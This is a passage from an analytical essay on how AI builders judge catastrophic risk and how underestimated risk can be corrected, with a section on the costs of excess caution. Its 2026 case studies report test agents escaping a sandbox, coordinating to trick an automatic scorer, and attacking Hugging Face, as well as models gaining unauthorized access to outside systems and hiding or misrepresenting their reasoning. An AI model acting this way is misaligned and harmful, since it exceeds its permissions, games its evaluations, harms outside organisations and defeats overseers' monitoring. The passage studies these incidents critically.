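Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses no matter whose they are. Suppose the company receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a thousandth of the loss. Its limit is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.099), or about 50 percent, while the limit for everybody together is 1 percent. Such a company could judge the risk correctly and still take a terrible gamble with other people's lives.

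### Builders who state a large risk

People who believed that nothing they made could kill them would put the probability of AI killing them close to zero. Many AI builders put it much higher, which is the main problem with the idea that this assumption explains their decisions.

A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of one version, which asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. At least half of the answers were five or more times the 1 percent limit in the example above, though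 these researchers might not agree that the loss would be 99 times the benefit.

That survey is now three years old, and its respondents had seen none of the AI agents of 2026. Kestin and Soares put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from around 50 percent to around 70 percent. These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and they were asked to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers can't show that opinion among researchers has shifted. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who did not. Kestin and Soares also suggest that researchers' choice of career may have biased the 2023 figures downwards.

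Company leaders have also given high estimates of the danger from AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at "between 10 and 25 percent". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Shortly before helping to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

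Amodei has continued to give such warnings. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he wrote of a "real danger" of damage on the scale of civilization. In June he compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. This view is close to the opposite of the assumption that the technologies people build cannot kill them.

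At a risk of 10 percent, the rule allows a project only if the loss is less than nine times the benefit, and at 25 percent only if it is less than three times. Few people would say any benefit is worth even a third as much as avoiding the ruin of civilization. *Making Sense of the Death Race* makes a similar point with bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure in fifty years. Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent is 10,000 times that limit.

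However, Amodei was estimating the risk from everybody's AI, and closing Anthropic would not eliminate that risk. To apply the rule to his company, we would need to know how much the risk changes if Anthropic carries on. All of these numbers are also guesses. Legg's range spans a factor of ten, and a builder who says 10 percent may be as badly calibrated as one who says 0.1 percent.

### Why they build anyway

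The thesis could still hold if the builders don't believe their own figures. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. Someone may repeat an argument about extinction because it sounds visionary, without expecting their own friends to die. This is one of three guesses on the website. The other two are that people in the field have grown used to enormous risks and that founders are optimistic by temperament.

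Most insider accounts from 2026 suggest that people who build AI do think it could kill them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Someone who resigns in protest may remember his colleagues' fears better than their reassurances, but Hubinger had not resigned and had more to lose by embarrassing his employer.

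A builder can also think that AI is dangerous mainly in other people's hands. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. One company may be right that it is the most careful, but if three companies each believe this, at least two are mistaken. Svenson's survey found a similar pattern among drivers, nearly all of whom thought themselves safer than the median. An outside comparison found only a small difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 graded Anthropic C+, the highest of any company, and OpenAI C. Both got D+ for existential safety. The index grades policies and disclosures, so it doesn't show whose models are safer.

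Competition can make building powerful AI seem the safer choice even when the risk is high. Suppose a company thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if it builds powerful AI and 20 percent if it leaves the field to its rivals. Both figures are far above the 1 percent limit, but the company has no risk-free option, and by its own estimate it makes the world safer by building. However, if its entry makes rivals test less to keep up, the true risk with the company in the race might be 22 percent. The company would then have increased the risk while believing that it had reduced it.

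Elon Musk has described a blunter version of this reasoning. He had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and, by his own account, dragged his feet. Then he concluded that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." *Making Sense of the Death Race* expresses doubt that such arguments were always the real motive. It notes that AI researchers now say China would otherwise get there first, but did not say this when OpenAI began.

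Rivals sometimes step in when a company refuses work on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department over safety, the department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic therefore lost business without keeping AI off those networks. Coxon had a similar worry, according to eWeek. He feared that even a careful company would come under pressure to accept more risk or fall behind, though he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners.

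The rewards are also very large. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both companies hoped for record-breaking share offerings, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe. Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", though Quartz points out that he is helping to lead the gold rush he describes. An employee can justify keeping a very good salary by reasoning that one person's resignation would change nothing.

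Of these explanations, competition and reward have the most direct evidence, and neither requires anybody to think that AI is harmless. But a builder who accepts that AI could one day kill everybody may still assume that this week's test is under control. Three cases from 2026 show how such narrower beliefs entered decisions. In each, it matters whether somebody had to show that the work was safe before it continued, or that it was dangerous before it stopped.

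### What OpenAI assumed about its test agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test as a precaution, to learn what safeguards its models would need. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers so that it could see their full abilities. Safety then depended on the sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

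OpenAI trusted that sandbox. Its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), said that such tests run in a "highly isolated environment". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. OpenAI's full technical report calls the environment "secure" in a heading, and explains that the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how the company understood the threat at the time. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to one internal service, which could itself reach the internet.

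Agents had been leaving each other messages on that service since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised OpenAI that it did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way to leave messages and reach the internet.

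*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI says that this effort gained them nothing on the test.

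The agents attacked another company without being asked to, and not out of hatred for people. Some agents objected that the attack was unethical and left. OpenAI had also set tasks that might be impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The behaviour resembles that of Russell's coffee robot, which breaks rules because they keep it from finishing its errand.

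Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day, a week after the main attack had ended.

Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, objects to calling the agents "rogue" and attributes what happened to ordinary design decisions. OpenAI had switched off the filters, and the isolation was weaker than assumed in the test. This account of the causes is fair, but it gives more reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence than to feel reassured. The agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about, and a company can't list unknown flaws when it validates a sandbox.

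OpenAI was not running its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It has since calculated that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is probably true of the version it was using by August. But an alert helps only if people act on it, and those who received one on 27 June understood roughly what the agents were doing and let the test continue. In effect, anyone who wanted to stop the test had to show that it was dangerous, just as the engineers who worried about Challenger's seals had to show that the launch was.

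OpenAI has reversed this for the most severe alerts. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. By calling the incident a "warning shot", OpenAI treated it as a disaster that almost happened. In experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people who saw a near miss that way took more precautions.

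OpenAI is the only source for what it believed beforehand and what its staff decided in June. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, so they did not check how well the safeguards worked.

Anthropic similarly assumed that some of its tests had no internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was real. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases. It missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that case in August, then searched 481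 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In British government tests of Claude Mythos 5, testers deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers no longer give models internet access by default.

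### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its models. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers.

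A written case of this kind puts the burden of proof on the builder, at least formally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in new ones. This is the same kind of evidence as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, and it is useful only to the extent that the new models resemble the old. The report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. It also claims that its list of dangers is sufficient, which nobody can prove, as with a fault tree.

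METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

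Two people can therefore agree that a risk is low but disagree about why. Good safeguards may keep a more capable model safe too, but if the risk is low because the current model can't do much harm, that reason disappears with the next model. METR had already had trouble measuring capability in June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them, though other evidence suggested that they were roughly in line with the trend (METR, 2026).

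The word "low" is also too imprecise to base a decision on. People might call both 0.5 percent and 5 percent low, but those figures led to opposite choices in the first example.

An earlier case shows how such reassurance can rest on missing evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. The break-in that Anthropic overlooked until August involved an early version of that model, in January. METR's statement was accurate, since the break-in happened in a test and not in public use, but the review could not take the break-in into account because nobody had found it yet.

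Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. In November METR published the results of a later engagement in which it had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. This time Anthropic withheld more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers, so competition affected how fast the company worked and also limited what outsiders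 could check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't act as a check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The point about authority is the strongest. METR's criticisms in October were blunt, so its social ties evidently did not silence it. Anthropic had to make a case, but it did not need METR or anyone else outside the company to accept that case before carrying on. The review came out more than three months after the date the assessment covered, and by then people at Anthropic had been relying on the models for some time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily.

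That same month, OpenAI applied a stricter test to a different danger. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack. Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if Anthropic followed the safeguards in its assessment. A few weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that the company would still release it broadly, at first limiting the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

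### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that safeguards would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

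The sources gave Mills two technical reasons. More capable models get better at earning rewards in training by cheating, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

The article draws on more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story but a tiny part of two large companies. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common the doubts are. The sources were anonymous, which makes their accounts harder to check, although the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October gives others an obvious reason to hide their names. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared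 that executives would choose profits over safety. The employees may be wrong about the executives' motives.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so has downsides. It also said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company told Mills that the fears were baseless.

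Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies, and Anthropic identifies the weakest point of that proposal in its reply. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Mills's account suggests that the burden of proof is different for release and for internal use. Before a release, somebody has to argue that the model is safe enough, which the companies have struggled to do. Inside the company, staff can already be using a model while they argue about whether it is safe. People who think of release as the dangerous step will therefore check the model too late, when staff may already be using it.

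Both companies' leaders have also called for slower development across the industry. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits, and Amodei wrote an essay in September about pacing frontier AI development. These appeals fit the race explanation, since a company that fears falling behind would prefer that everyone slow down together. But they don't prove it, because a company can also ask for a slowdown that it never expects to get.

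### What governments said

Governments can put the burden of proof on builders by law. Amodei asked for this in his June essay, proposing that powerful models pass technical tests like those American regulators require for aircraft. In September, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, went further and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Fortune, 2026). No builder could honestly give such a guarantee, because no safety calculation can rule out a mistake in its own argument.

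President Donald Trump came closest to stating the assumption on 14 September, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But in October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Companies make the same argument about their rivals. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A politician's words to different audiences are poor evidence of private belief. If Trump meant what he said, he accepts that AI carries some danger but would still leave builders to judge most of it themselves.

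On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so each company can still choose its own value of *p*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

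## What corrects underestimated risk, and what excess caution costs

Engineers, psychologists and regulators have several ways to correct underestimates of risk. Each works against particular mistakes, and researchers have tested only a few in experiments. People can also overcorrect, and some precautions have killed people.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) described a remedy that needs only one meeting. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team that it has failed spectacularly. Team members each write down possible reasons, then take turns reading them out. Klein wanted to reduce overconfidence and make it safe to voice doubts. In one session, a man who had been silent through a long earlier meeting pointed out that a program for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. Its developers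 already had a faster method, which they had been reluctant to mention.

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. Being told that the event was certain made more difference than looking back from the future. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones. Klein therefore misreported the study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

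Later experiments tested the premortem itself. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and a colleague asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. Premortems reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, but nobody knew how much confidence the plan deserved. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff asked 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to identify risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams also found more of the serious problems that had surprised the planners of the real project on which the task was based. The 2016 study is better evidence, though it involved only about twenty teams and one plan.

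*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Premortems made them less confident, but also more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An engineer who imagines an accident and blames the weather has little reason to change the design. In timed field exercises, however, teams of army cadets that used premortems committed fewer fouls than teams that used a standard military method.

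People can use a premortem for disasters that have never happened, because it starts from an imagined failure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers imagine bad outcomes, trace them back to the decisions most open to misjudgement, and add anything they learn to the safety case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar approach to human extinction, asking how AI could contribute to it and why safeguards might fail. It also warns against confusing such scenarios with forecasts. A premortem can show a team what to check, but it can't show how likely a failure is.

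### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting estimates how likely a failure is from what happened to other people's projects. A planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Feynman reasoned similarly when he judged the Shuttle by the failure rate of earlier rockets. The method is meant to correct optimism, and it does not require planners to find the flaws in their own plans.

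The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed reference class forecasting in 1979, and the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to large public works. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives his figures for railways. Planners should add 40 percent to their estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, or 68 percent to reduce the chance of an overrun to 10 percent.

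Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5 percent on 39 transport projects approved after that, compared with 38 percent on 50 public projects from the previous two decades. Part of this improvement comes from budgets now including an allowance for overruns. If a railway estimated at £100 million really costs £138 million, raising its budget to £131 million cuts the overrun to about 5 percent without saving any money. The higher figure still helps officials decide whether the railway is worth building.

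Park's two groups also differ, since 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, and the study left out cancelled projects. Park therefore also compared the British projects with 68 American ones that did not use the method. After adjusting for the two countries' different allowances, the British projects came in about 5 percent under budget and the American ones about 8 percent over. Among roads alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

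Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable but mixed results. One problem is that sponsors can submit a low first estimate, knowing that somebody will raise it. The method can also make people too cautious. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that it would have prevented some good dams as well as some bad ones, without improving the results overall.

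The method works least well for the dangers that matter most here. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that the method may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) says that comparable projects are harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, but that such projects are especially likely to benefit from the comparison. That is reasonable advice about a budget, because most new technologies have cost more than their builders expected. It is much less helpful about extinction, because a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing what to compare AI with. None of humanity's inventions has wiped it out, but many species have died out after meeting a more capable competitor, and AI could be compared with either.

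### Safety factors

Engineers can use a safety factor to allow for their own mistakes without knowing how often similar designs have failed. The factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the highest load they expect it to bear. Large passenger aircraft need a factor of 1.5. In 2006 a test wing for the Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the expected maximum, so Airbus strengthened the design. The margin helps protect people when engineers misjudge the load or the strength, even if nobody has identified the error.

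Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing. Suppose a bridge can carry 150 tonnes on average and its heaviest load in a year averages 100 tonnes, so its safety factor is 1.5. If both figures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes, the chance that the load exceeds the strength in a given year is about 0.9 percent. If better steel reduces the standard deviation of the strength to 5 tonnes, that chance falls to about 0.08 percent, although the safety factor is still 1.5.

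Bridges and aircraft have a good safety record, though it is hard to separate the effect of safety factors from that of better materials and inspections. A safety margin protects only against the kind of failure it was designed for. For example, a thicker hull may resist more pressure but still crack after repeated dives.

AI developers have no measurement equivalent to the load that breaks a wing. They could still prepare for a model more capable than their tests suggest, much as the scientists at Castle Bravo kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from a larger explosion than they expected. But nobody knows how much extra capability to allow for, or whether a safeguard that works on one model will weaken gradually or fail suddenly as models become more capable.

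### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

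In 1976 the United States started a confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The system counters the tendency to treat near misses as successes, and it lets airlines learn from each other's near misses.

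Suppose crews that misread a misleading chart crash 2 percent of the time, and report 10 percent of the misreadings they survive. Each misreading then has a 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8 percent chance of producing a report. The chance that a report comes before the first crash is 9.8 / (9.8 + 2), or about 83 percent. If half of all misreadings caused a crash, the chance would be only 5 / (5 + 50), or about 9 percent. Reporting therefore works much better for dangers that people usually survive than for those that usually kill them the first time.

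Nobody has tested the reporting system in a controlled trial. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning instruments have also improved. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. AI companies have already had incidents that would suit a similar system. For example, some of Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and other companies could check their own tests for the same error.

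### Reviewers who do not gain from approval

Independent reviewers address a different problem, which is that people judge evidence more kindly when their income depends on the conclusion. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for about half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

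Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above. According to results published in 2013, auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of rechecking.

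Inspectors can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk that way. An independent reviewer of AI may therefore be honest and still wrong. A reviewer also needs the power to stop a project, which METR did not have when it reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment.

Independence can also make a reviewer too cautious, because a reviewer who gains nothing from approval may still have a personal reason to refuse. An official who approves a drug that kills people may lose their job, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely find out that a faster decision would have saved them.

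### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes builders pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a financial reason to be careful. That incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed everything they own. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion would halve that chance, preventing an average of 0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion of damage. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it an average of just 0.005 × $50 billion = $0.25 billion, and a company that cares only about money will not buy it.

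Compulsory insurance could change that decision. If the company had to insure itself for $250 billion and the insurer charged a fair price, the safeguard would reduce the premium by 0.005 × $250 billion = $1.25 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs. The insurer would have to know that the safeguard works, and people outside the company would still bear any damage above $250 billion.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, for example by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and paying for safety research. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, while others have set prices too low in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

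Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish a company for faulty products. For AI he proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from one specialised insurer that the major developers jointly own. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research. His case rests on economic theory and examples from other industries, and no country has tried the proposal on AI.

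A nuclear accident can cost far more than the money set aside to pay for it. American reactor operators have about $16 billion of cover between them for an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. An insurer that covered only part of such a loss could still improve safety, because it would want to avoid paying that part. But a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to make a claim, so an insurer has no financial reason to charge more for that risk than for a disaster that would only bankrupt it.

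### Dangers without a record of failures

Reference class forecasting and incident reporting both depend on a record of earlier failures or near misses. Insurers can inspect a new technology that has no such record, but they will struggle to set a fair price for covering it. All three remedies suit aviation, where accidents are rare but small errors are common and people survive to describe them. They are much weaker for a new technology. For a disaster that nobody would survive, they can draw only on milder events, which may have different causes.

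Premortems, safety factors and independent review can begin before anything has gone wrong. But they do not measure the remaining risk, so people who rely on them could be too cautious without knowing it.

### Deaths after Japan and Germany closed reactors

After the Fukushima meltdowns, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 40 percent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity as a result, and that more of them died during very cold weather. The blog Unintended Consequences quotes the paper's estimate of at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, in areas with 28 percent of Japan's population.

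The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the same research, compares this with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 expected from radiation. Those total 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from high prices in the areas studied. The conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on applying the estimate to the whole country, which gives 1,280 / 0.28, or about 4,600 deaths in four years. That assumes people elsewhere faced similar price rises and responded in the same way. The abstract of a later version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports deaths from the cold but drops the comparison with the accident.

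The comparison is also odd because the evacuation was a precaution. If we count the deaths it caused as deaths from caution, radiation accounts for only 130 of the total. But some evacuation was surely necessary, and without it more people would have been exposed to radiation.

Even if the national figure is right, the shutdown may not have been a mistake, because it may have prevented another accident. About 4,600 deaths in four years is about 1,150 a year. Counting only deaths, the shutdown would be worthwhile if it prevented an accident like Fukushima about every 14 months. Reactors had never failed nearly that often, so a long shutdown of every plant looks excessive by this measure. A short one is easier to defend, because officials did not at first know which other plants had the same weaknesses. Counting only deaths also leaves out the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their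 homes.

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. They used hourly records to estimate how each power plant would have operated if the reactors had stayed open.

The number of deaths is an estimate, not a direct count. It combines a model of power plants with earlier research on how deadly air pollution is, and an error in either would change it. It would also be too high if Germany built wind and solar power faster because it was giving up nuclear power. The version published in 2022 put the total cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, less than the roughly $12 billion estimated in 2019. Even the lower cost would be justified only if the nuclear risk were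 far higher than most experts believe.

### Driving instead of flying

Individuals, like governments, can make this mistake. After terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next twelve months with those of the previous five years, and estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 extra people had died, about six times the 246 passengers and crew killed on the hijacked planes.

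In 2003 Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that attacks on the scale of September 11, 2001 would have to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving. Travellers could not know at the time that no more attacks would follow, but few can have expected one every month.

Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,500 extra deaths is uncertain. It is less than 4 percent of the roughly 42,000 Americans who died on the roads each year, so a small error in estimating how many would have died anyway changes it a lot. The cause of the increase is also disputed. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues argued that it was concentrated in the Northeast and involved more drivers impaired by alcohol or drugs, which suggests stress more than a fear of flying. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 that deaths had risen most in the states where driving had increased. Both explanations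 may be partly right, in which case avoiding planes caused only some of the 1,500 deaths.

### Weighing reversible and irreversible mistakes

A regulator can make two mistakes about a new technology: approving a dangerous one or holding back a safe one. Suppose that a year's delay would cost *C* lives, because people would go without the technology's benefits. The technology has a chance *p* of being dangerous, in which case it would kill *L* people, and a year of testing has a chance *d* of revealing the danger in time. On average, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

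*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the delay would lead to 1,000 deaths and the tests have a 20 percent chance of finding the danger. If a dangerous technology would kill 10,000 people, the regulator should wait only if *p*, the probability that the technology is dangerous, is above 1,000 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 50 percent. That threshold falls to about 1 in 1.6 million if the technology would kill all 8 billion people alive.

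That second threshold is so low that it could justify blocking almost anything. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million, so a regulator also needs a plausible account of how the technology could kill everyone, supported by evidence such as near misses or dangerous behaviour in tests. A vaccine for one more strain of flu would not meet this standard, but an AI system that can break into other organisations' computers comes much closer.

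In the formula, *d* is zero if nobody learns anything during a delay. The delay then leads to deaths without preventing a disaster. It can also increase the danger if a less careful rival releases the technology first.

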